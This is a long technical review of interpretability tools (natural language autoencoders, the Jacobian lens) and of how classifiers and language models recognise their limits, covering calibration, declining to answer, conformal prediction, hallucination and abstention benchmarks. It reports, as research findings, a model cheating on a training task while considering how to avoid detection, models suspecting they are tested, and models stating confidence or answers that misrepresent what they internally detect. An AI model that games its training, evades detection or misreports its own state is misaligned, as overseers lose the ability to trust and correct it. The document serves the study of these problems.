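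The researchers also tested descriptions by intervention. Claude had to complete a couplet that began with a man grabbing a carrot, and the tool's description indicated that Claude was planning to end with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to convert both versions into vectors, and added the difference to Claude's activations. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts, so the description had captured something that influenced the output.

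Many of the details are false. For example, a description may name a particular king when the passage mentions only the dynasty. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes figures for the Opus 4.6 version, in which 64% of claims about a text's theme were true of the text, compared with 28% of claims about a particular person or thing and 24% of claims about other details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

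The same test examined whether good reconstruction is a sign that the descriptions are true. The experimenters trained two versions of the tool on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. One version started from Claude's ordinary summaries, and the other started from summaries that Claude was asked to fill with falsehoods.

| Starting summaries | Variation explained | Claims true of the text |
|---|---|---|
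| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The second version reconstructed the activations almost as well, even though nearly everything it wrote was false. One likely reason is that both versions usually quoted the last word correctly, and reconstruction depends mostly on that part of the description. Training reduced the share of the ordinary version's claims that were true from 21% to 7.6%. As with surrogate models and sparse autoencoders, a close numerical match does not show that the explanation is true.

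The experiment used an old, small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6 was far more truthful, even though it reconstructed less of the variation. The comparison also checks claims against the text, because nobody has a correct description of the activations. If a model misread a passage, an accurate description of its activations would be wrong about the text.

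This makes the most valuable uses the hardest to verify. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that when the model Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the tool's descriptions showed the model considering how to avoid detection. A thought that the model never wrote down can't be checked against any text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem with descriptions in which a model suspected that it was being tested. As a check, they made the tests more realistic, and such descriptions became rarer. This result supports the tool's overall counts but gives much less assurance about any one description.

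The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a tool that produces single words instead of sentences. It estimates how activations at a middle layer affect the model's later output, averaged over a large body of text, and lists the words those activations make more likely. It has no verbaliser that could make up an explanation, but its lists can contain irrelevant words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced part of this problem to positions in the text that add noise to the average. Their revised lens largely discards these positions and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

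Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained a classifier on J-lens readings to distinguish chains of thought that benchmarks label faithful from those they label unfaithful. Averaged over five data sets, its balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on the two kinds) was 0.749 for a Qwen3 model and 0.737 for Llama 3.1. Guessing gives 0.5, and a language model that judged the Qwen3 reasoning by its text alone averaged about 0.58. The internal readings clearly help, but an error rate of around one in four is too high to rely on them to judge a single explanation. The classifier also depends on the benchmarks' labels, so it can be no better a guide to faithfulness than they are.

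Developers increasingly need such tools because their models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning in its chain of thought. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of explaining every mechanism in a network, towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The company now monitors deployed models using tools that translate activations into text, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

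## Measuring whether a system recognises its limits

A system's stated confidence, whether a percentage from a bird classifier or "I'm fairly sure" from a language model, is easier to check than its explanation. Anyone with the correct answers can count how often the system was right at each level of confidence. But this checks only one of the two limits that Phillips and colleagues describe, where the input is within the system's domain but the system can't identify it, such as a blurred image of a bird. Inputs outside the domain, such as an image of an apple, need a different test.

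*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that can decline to answer, attributes the two limits to different causes. A system can fail on an input inside its domain because the available information doesn't settle the answer, as when two species look the same in photographs, or because the model is too simple for the pattern it has to learn. Collecting more examples of the same kind fixes neither problem. An input outside the domain differs too much from the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken, conditions have changed, or someone has designed the input to fool the model.

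A separate filter can detect unfamiliar inputs before they reach the model by comparing them with the training data, but detecting ambiguous inputs usually requires the model's own output.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a bird classifier names the species in 200 photographs. It gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right.

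The most popular measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. For the bird classifier, this gives ½ × |0.70 − 0.90| + ½ × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10.

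Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the calibration error can depend on how answers are grouped. If another classifier is right on 80 of 100 answers given at 90% confidence and 70 of 100 given at 60%, its calibration error is also 0.10. But if a researcher puts all 200 answers in one group, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 75%, so the calibration error is zero. Real classifiers produce many different confidence values, so researchers have to choose where each group begins and ends.

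The Brier score needs no groups. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower score is better. The first classifier scores 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by assigning a probability of 50% every time. Roschewitz and colleagues use a fuller version of the score that compares the probability of every possible class with the correct label.

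A perfectly calibrated system may still produce confidence scores that don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If the first classifier gave 65% confidence for all 200 photographs, its calibration error would be zero, because it is right on 130 of them. But a user couldn't use those scores to decide which answers to check.

### Errors against the share of cases answered

A more direct test is to let the system decline the cases in which it is least confident and measure the error rate on the rest. Researchers plot the error rate against the share of cases answered or the share declined, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls the result an error-reject curve. Declining the half of cases in which it is least confident lowers the bird classifier's error rate from 35% (70 of 200 answers) to 30% (30 of 100).

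Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such results with a perfect ordering, in which the system answers every case it would get right before any it would get wrong. If its accuracy on all cases is a and it answers a share c of them, the best possible accuracy is

1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

The bird classifier has a = 0.65, so with a perfect ordering it could answer half of the photographs without error. Its actual error rate is 30%, which is 30 percentage points above the ideal. No classifier can be expected to close that gap completely, because some photographs don't contain enough information to identify the bird. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the rest of the gap to weak models, bad ordering, chance variation in small samples, and practical problems such as changes in the data.

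They also show that rescaling confidence values after training, a common way to correct overconfidence, does little to change how cases are ranked. Lowering the bird classifier's 90% to 70% would remove its calibration error, but the same 100 photographs would still rank first, and 30 of the answers would still be wrong. Reducing the error rate requires a score that ranks the cases differently, such as one that combines several models or uses more information about each input.

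### When a system should decline

C. K. Chow worked out the best policy in 1970 for a system whose probabilities are correct. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state the rule for a case in which a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs c, where c is less than 0.5. The system should decline if

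p ≤ 1 − c

where p is the probability of the most likely class. An answer that is right with probability p costs 1 − p on average, so it is worth giving only if 1 − p is less than c. If a wrong identification costs £100 and an expert's opinion costs £20, then c is 0.2, and the classifier should answer only when its confidence is above 80%.

Under this rule, the bird classifier would answer the 100 photographs at 90% confidence and send the others to the expert. Its 30 mistakes would cost £3,000 and the expert £2,000, for a total of £5,000, whereas sending all 200 photographs to the expert would have cost £4,000. The rule fails here because only 70% of the confident answers were right, which is below the 80% threshold. Although the rescaling did not improve the ordering, it is valuable here because the classifier would decline every photograph if its confidence values were corrected.

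*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that people can't always quantify how bad it is for a system to decline a case. They can instead set a maximum error rate and have the system answer as many cases as it can within that limit.

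### Why a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar object

Most methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs calculate a score from an ordinary classifier and flag any input whose score passes a threshold. The simplest uses the classifier's highest class probability and treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity. To see why this fails, it helps to know where the probabilities come from. A neural network gives each class k a raw score z_k, and a formula called softmax converts these into probabilities that add up to 1:

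p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Suppose a network trained only on images of cats and dogs receives an image of an aeroplane and outputs raw scores of 0 for cat and 6 for dog. The softmax formula converts these scores into a 99.8% probability of "dog", but that probability only compares dog with cat. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a network learns only what separates cats from dogs. If the aeroplane happens to have features that the network uses to recognise dogs, the network will confidently classify it as a dog.

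Softmax also discards the overall size of the raw scores. An image with scores of 10 and 16 gets the same probabilities as the aeroplane. Another measure, the energy score, keeps this information:

energy = −log Σ exp(z_k)

The energy is about −6 for the aeroplane and −16 for the other image. Energy helps if unfamiliar objects produce low scores for every class, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they will.

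Other methods compare the network's activations for an input, taken just before the class scores, with its activations for the training images. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The network had never been trained to tell dogs from cats, so its activations for the two overlapped heavily. A standard distance measure scored only 0.537 at separating the dogs from the familiar images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

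They also tested 14 large image classifiers using probability, energy and similar scores. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the classifiers accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

These scores also don't separate the two limits. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard training set, show several objects that each have their own label. Classifiers are often uncertain about such photographs, even though the images are familiar. Li and colleagues tried to use this uncertainty to distinguish them from unfamiliar images, but scored only about 0.6 on the same scale. A system that relies on uncertainty scores may be right to decline in both cases, but it can't accurately tell the user whether the input was ambiguous or unfamiliar.

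Several obvious remedies helped less than one might hope:

- Training a network to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images improved detection on most tests. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects, which the network should have been able to recognise.
- Adding an "other" class worked only for objects similar to the examples in it. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice.
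- Larger models trained on more data did better, but improved slowly on the hardest comparisons.

Li and colleagues call part of the remaining error irreducible, because even a detector trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images couldn't separate them all. But that detector was linear, so a more flexible one might do better.

Systems also don't always get unfamiliar inputs wrong. In a language test, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another failed to flag at least 92% of the examples from two other data sets. One of these sets uses the same task with different sentences, so the model's confidence may have been justified. Li and colleagues argue that engineers should often want a model to handle images from a new hospital instead of rejecting them.

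### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a range or set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. For a model that predicts how much heating a building needs, the basic version works as follows:

1. Train the model on part of the data, and set aside n other buildings for calibration.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error on each calibration building.
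3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Call this error q.
4. For a new building, report the range from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

With 99 calibration buildings and a miss rate of 10%, q is the 90th smallest error. If q is 3 units and the model predicts 20, the range is 17 to 23. The method guarantees that

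Pr(the true value is in the range) ≥ 1 − α

If the new building comes from the same source as the calibration buildings, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true value. The guarantee holds for any model, even an inaccurate one, though an inaccurate model's ranges will be wide.

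For a classifier, the output is a set of labels. A bird classifier might return one species for a sharp photograph and five for a blurred one, so a large set indicates that the classifier cannot narrow the input to one label. But if the photograph shows an apple, no set of bird species can contain the right answer.

The guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose a medical model's ranges contain the true value for 95% of adults but only 45% of children, and 900 of 1,000 patients are adults. The ranges are then right for 855 adults and 45 children, or 90% of all patients. If half of the patients were children, the overall rate would fall to 70%, even though the rate for each group stayed the same. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this effect and the opposite one, in which the rate can rise above the target when easy cases become more common.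 *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantee to a class of such changes, but users have to specify the class in advance.

The proof also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and new cases are interchangeable. Engineers can break this assumption by accident. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) showed this with data on jet engines approaching failure. In one version of the experiment, the calibration readings came from engines that had also supplied training data. As a result, coverage (the share of ranges that contain the true value) was 2 to 6 percentage points lower on new engines, and up to 12 points lower for the worst-covered stage of an engine's life. The ranges were also 10–30% narrower, so they looked more precise. Calibrating on whole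 engines kept out of training avoided the problem.

### How the methods fare when the data change

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers for eight tasks and tested them on images that differed from the training data in realistic ways, such as X-rays from different scanners and wildlife photographs from new locations. They compared several ways of correcting the classifiers' confidence after training. The simplest, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by the same number. Dividing the aeroplane's scores by 3, for example, would lower the confidence in "dog" from 99.8% to 88%.

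Methods designed for changed data were not reliably better than temperature scaling. Adding a small number of unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data helped single models most, even for medical scans. This often made calibration worse on unchanged data, so an engineer may have to choose which conditions matter more. Averaging several models and starting from a large pretrained model also helped, but adding the texture pictures often hurt the averaged models.

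Declining to answer also seems to become less effective. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports tests on images with five levels of artificial corruption and on cancer slides from a different hospital system. As the changes became more severe, accuracy fell further below that of a perfect ordering. The paper interprets this as a sign that declining no longer separates easy cases from hard ones. That is plausible, but the gap can also widen simply because there are more errors. A classifier that answered a random half of the cases would be 5 points below the ideal if its overall accuracy was 95%, and 35 points below if it was 65%.

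Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods for producing ranges on seven engineering data sets, always aiming for 95% coverage. They tested each method under the original conditions, under a mild change that made some familiar conditions more common, and under a severe change. In five of the data sets, the severe change took the model beyond its training range, for example to hotter weather or faster ships. These four methods illustrate the results:

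| Method | Original conditions | Mild change | Worst subgroup, mild change | Severe change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five neural networks combined | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Basic conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Conformal prediction with wider ranges far from the training data | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Weighted conformal prediction, answered cases only | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% |

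The basic method failed when Lawal and colleagues tested heating predictions on buildings unlike those in the training data. The models were trained on buildings with windows covering up to 25% of the floor area and tested on buildings at 40%. Models built from decision trees give the same output for any input beyond their training range, so two of them predicted an average of 22.8 units when the true average was 25.4. The tree-based methods' prediction ranges contained the true value for only 2–4% of these buildings. Calibration couldn't correct this because it measured errors on buildings the models predicted well.

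A method can also achieve high coverage with ranges too wide to be useful. On the ship data, one method covered every case after the severe change, but its ranges were twice as wide as the entire spread of values in the data.

Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, and gives no range if too few of them do. After the severe change, it gave no range for 85% of cases on average, and for 98% in the five data sets that went beyond the training range. A system that recognises its limits should behave this way. However, on a data set on concrete strength, it still gave ranges for 3% of cases, and only 67% of those ranges contained the true value. It can also fail to give a range for reasons unrelated to the input. On a small yacht data set, it gave none for 31% of cases under the original conditions because it had too few calibration cases.

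Inputs can also look normal after a change. In one data set, engineers calibrated an air-quality sensor before December and used it through the winter. For any single measurement, at most 1.6% of the winter readings were outside the training range, so a check for unusual values would have flagged few of them. But the relationship between the sensor's signal and the true carbon monoxide level had changed. One method's monthly coverage was 69% to 74% from December to March, compared with at least 93% on earlier data it had not trained on.

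The damage is hard to predict even when the change in conditions is obvious. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain tasks with models trained on data from before February 2020, calibrated on data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested on later data. The target was 90% coverage. Average coverage fell from 93.5% to 21.8% for predicting shipping conditions and from 90.8% to 13.7% for payment terms, but stayed at 99.9% for predicting the sales office. In the worst cases, the models' sets of answers became smaller as they became less reliable, so the predictions would have looked more precise to users.

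Three standard tests for changes in the data flagged a change in all eight tasks, but the strength of the test results had almost no relation to the loss of coverage. A method that adjusts its cut-off as the true outcomes arrive restored much of the coverage in the three worst cases. In one of them, however, the prediction sets grew to include 74–89% of the 459 possible answers, too many to be useful.

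Lee found a better warning sign in the models' explanations. In the models that failed badly, one feature tended to account for a large share of the total SHAP importance. The model for shipping conditions, for example, relied mainly on document numbers, few of which appeared in both the training and test data. Across 16 tasks, including eight from outside the supply chain, the correlation between this share and the loss of coverage was 0.85. Lee suggests checking any model in which one feature has more than 40% of the importance, although the sales-office model exceeded that level and lost no coverage. On the eight supply-chain tasks, the correlation was only 0.43 for neural networks, compared with 0.83 for the tree-based models Lee mainly studied.

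## How well language models recognise and state their limits

A language model can decline a question by writing "I don't know", but it often gives a plausible but false answer instead, which researchers call a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

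### Why imitating text produces errors

Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to imitate text, leads to errors even if every sentence in that text is true.

Their proof turns the model into a classifier. A language model gives every possible sentence a probability, so one can label a sentence "valid" if its probability exceeds a threshold and "false" otherwise. If these labels are often wrong, the model must also write many false sentences:

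errors written ≥ 2 × sentences mislabelled − |V| / |E| − δ

The first two terms are rates, and the mislabelling rate is measured on a test set that is half valid and half false. V is the set of valid replies and E is the set of false ones. For a birthday, E contains 364 wrong dates, so |V| / |E| is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how miscalibrated the model is at the threshold, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small.

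Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. For such facts, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier, simpler version of this result that didn't include questions or the option of saying "I don't know".

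The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that answered only from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training, the stage after pretraining, could in principle teach a language model to decline in the same way.

### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training falls short because developers optimise models for tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could still score it lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

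Their remedy is to add a penalty to existing tests and state it in the instructions. The test sets a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At 90% confidence it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. This is Chow's rule from the previous section, rescaled so that declining scores zero.

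Some exams for people, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, penalise wrong answers. When a test for language models states how confident a model should be before answering, testers can raise that threshold along with the penalty and check whether the model answers fewer questions and makes fewer errors.

Like Chow's rule, the proposal fails if a model is overconfident. Stating the threshold may also change little unless developers train models to follow it. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays despite an instruction to answer only if it knew.

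Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") don't account for how serious an error is or the many ways of hedging. They argue that the way tests are graded rewards guessing, but they don't measure how much of today's guessing results from it.

### How often leading models guess

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched a factual benchmark called AA-Omniscience. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and declining to answer earns 0, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.5. AA-Omniscience is now one of nine benchmarks in the company's main ranking of models.

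The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is calculated only over questions the model did not answer correctly, so it is not the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and has a 50% rate gives wrong answers to 10% of all questions, while one that answers 50% correctly and has an 11% rate gives wrong answers to 5.5%.

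In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also answered a larger share of questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, so its high rate applies to fewer remaining questions than most models' rates do.

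The published scores make it possible to estimate how four of these models would rank under harsher penalties:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

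Fable leads clearly when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point. At 3 points, Fable and the two Gemini models are roughly level, and at 9 points Argon leads although it has the least knowledge. The best model therefore depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. These estimates assume that the models would give the same answers under every penalty, but a model told about a higher penalty might decline to answer more often.

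The rate measures guessing only loosely, because it counts a falsehood repeated from training text as a guess and a lucky guess as a right answer. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate on the benchmark, at 8%.

Developers' published hallucination rates can differ widely from independent measurements. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra initially gave a rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% later that day (Fortune, 2026). Artificial Analysis found a rate of 50% for the same model. Such figures can't be compared unless they use the same questions and the same denominator.

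### Four ways to read a model's confidence

A system needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right to decline at the right moments. Researchers have four main ways to get this estimate from a language model.

A model calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that it could write next, so using these probabilities to measure its confidence takes almost no extra computation. But they depend on an answer's wording as well as its meaning. If a model is certain of a date but might write either "30 September" or "September 30", each version gets only part of the probability. Post-training can also distort these probabilities. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the outputs its developers want.

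**Agreement among repeated answers.** The experimenter asks the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. In semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, answers with the same meaning go into one group, and the measure is

H = −Σ p(m) × log p(m)

where p(m) is the share of answers with meaning m. If every answer means the same, H is 0. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays give log 3, or about 1.1, which correctly signals that the model doesn't know. But a model can also be consistently wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked the same model ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3. Two meanings give an entropy of at most 0.69, so the measure shows less uncertainty than for the birthdays, although all ten answers were wrong.

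Users can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, without any access to its internals. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that, with the right prompt, larger models gave better-calibrated probabilities of being correct. But *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several later studies which found that confidence expressed in words performed poorly and transferred badly to new tasks.

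Researchers can also train a probe to estimate the model's confidence from its activations, though the model may not use that information when it writes its answer.

### Whether the wording matches the internal confidence

A model that writes "this must be correct" while its internal state indicates doubt is giving an inaccurate account of itself, even if the answer turns out to be right. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured this mismatch at each step of a chain of thought:

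F = 1 − | D − C |

D is another language model's rating of how decisive the wording sounds, and C is an estimate of internal confidence. Both run from 0 to 1. A step with a D of 0.9 and a C of 0.6 scores 0.7.

They calculated C in three ways. One used token probabilities, and another combined these with the model's activations. The third restarted the reasoning ten times from the same point and counted how often the new text agreed with the original step. The averages below are for two of their seven models, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition and on HLE, a set of very hard expert questions:

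| Model and questions | Answers right | Wording | Token probabilities | Activations | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 63% | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, HLE | 6% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 87% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 11% | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

On HLE, the confidence DeepSeek-R1-8B expressed in words was on average close to all three estimates of its internal confidence. But that confidence was far too high, as only 6% of its answers were right. Training the model to express its internal confidence more accurately would not have corrected the overconfidence.

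The result can depend heavily on the measure. For QwQ-32B's reasoning on HLE, the three estimates were 0.61, 0.82 and 0.70, so its wording looks roughly honest judged by the token probabilities but much too cautious judged by the activations. The scales are also partly arbitrary. The token measure has no natural maximum, so Gani and colleagues divided it by 8 and capped it at 1. A different divisor would change the apparent mismatch.

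They conclude that reasoning models have systematic difficulty expressing their internal confidence, and that reasoning training does not by itself reduce this difficulty. Prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly did not help reasoning models. Because the three estimates differ widely, the evidence that a mismatch exists is stronger than the evidence about its size.

### Questions that have no right answer

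A model's confidence in its answer is no help when the question is faulty. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of body weight, and its owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. A model might assume a weight of 10 kg without saying so and answer 50 mg. The arithmetic is correct, so every measure of confidence could be high even though the weight was assumed.

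*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) treats failures to abstain as answers to a different question from the one the user asked. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) supports separating these failures from ordinary wrong answers. In its tests on five models with 2 to 14 billion weights, telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones required a different signal from telling right answers from wrong ones. The same held for real users' questions that rested on false assumptions. A single confidence threshold, such as the one Kalai and colleagues propose, is therefore unlikely to catch both kinds of failure.

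AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues assembled from 20 data sets, is the main test of whether models decline unanswerable questions. It contains more than 35,000 such questions of six kinds: the answer is unknown, the premise is false, the model's information may be out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. A reply counts as an abstention if it withholds a definite answer, so "5 mg for each kilogram she weighs, so I need her weight" would count.

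The models in the original study date from 2024 and early 2025. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines to answer. Models declined nearly all the questions in one set with unknown answers but almost none in a medical set called MediQ. Size made almost no difference, since versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion weights abstained about equally well. Because a model could maximise its score by declining everything, the researchers also included answerable questions, which models rarely declined. The language model that graded the replies agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

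Newer models still often fail to abstain when a question lacks necessary information. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of such questions, although they solved most of the complete ones. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) evaluates its models on 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, 44.7% of them unanswerable, and notes that the benchmark sorts questions into only two classes.

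### What reasoning training does to abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them, and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24%. The reduction appeared even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training had targeted. When a question lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often invented it. Their chains of thought contained more expressions of doubt, but their final answers were still definite.

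Allowing the s1.1 model to write more before answering improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when researchers varied its reasoning effort. A more recent comparison shows a pattern similar to s1.1's. Artificial Analysis lists a hallucination rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, compared with the 11% it reported at high effort.

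Rewarding models only for correct answers probably makes them less likely to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The first two stages, which used example replies and people's preferences, improved abstention on most kinds of question. The last stage rewarded outputs that a program could check, such as correct answers to mathematics problems, and abstention fell. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that such a reward gives a model nothing for declining to answer.

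*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with people. All the models were worse than the people at spotting unanswerable questions. People spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, while the models tended to write more on the unanswerable ones. Yet the models typically identified what was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning.

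The comparison somewhat favours people. The 83 participants whose results counted had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable" before writing anything else. The models received only a general warning that information might be missing, and had to point out the problem themselves in a free-form reply.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small reasoning models with a new reward for correct abstentions as well as correct answers. It also penalised any reasoning that continued after the model had determined whether crucial information was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, chains of thought became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions. So reasoning doesn't have to harm abstention. But the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so it is unclear how well the improvement would carry over to other kinds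 of question.

In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, models abstained more often when the prompt described the situations in which they should not answer, without refusing many more answerable questions.

### Internal signals that don't reach the answer

If a model recognises early that a problem lacks necessary information but answers anyway, it has detected the problem and failed to report it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reached this conclusion about reasoning models, finding that they internally represented whether a problem was solvable but did not abstain when it was not.

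Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tried to separate recognising that a problem is unsolvable from stating it. They used 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 versions that lacked essential information or contained a contradiction. For each of seven models, they trained one probe to predict whether the problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model's text would treat it as solvable. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the first type of probe scored 0.66 to 0.87 and the second scored 0.83 to 0.94.

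When a model invented a solution to an unsolvable problem, the verdict reading changed more than the solvability reading. Similarly, a prompt warning Gemma 4 that a problem might be unsolvable changed only the verdict reading in 35% of cases and only the solvability reading in 7%. The warning seems to have mostly changed what the model reported rather than what it had detected.

This is reasonable evidence that models often detect more than they report, but the word "knowledge" in the title is too strong for some models. The probe for Llama 3.1 scored 0.66, so it often failed to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. The verdict probe also learned from labels based on the model's own text, so its output should be expected to change when the text does. The more convincing evidence is that Xiros and colleagues increased abstention by adding the probes' directions to the model's activations.

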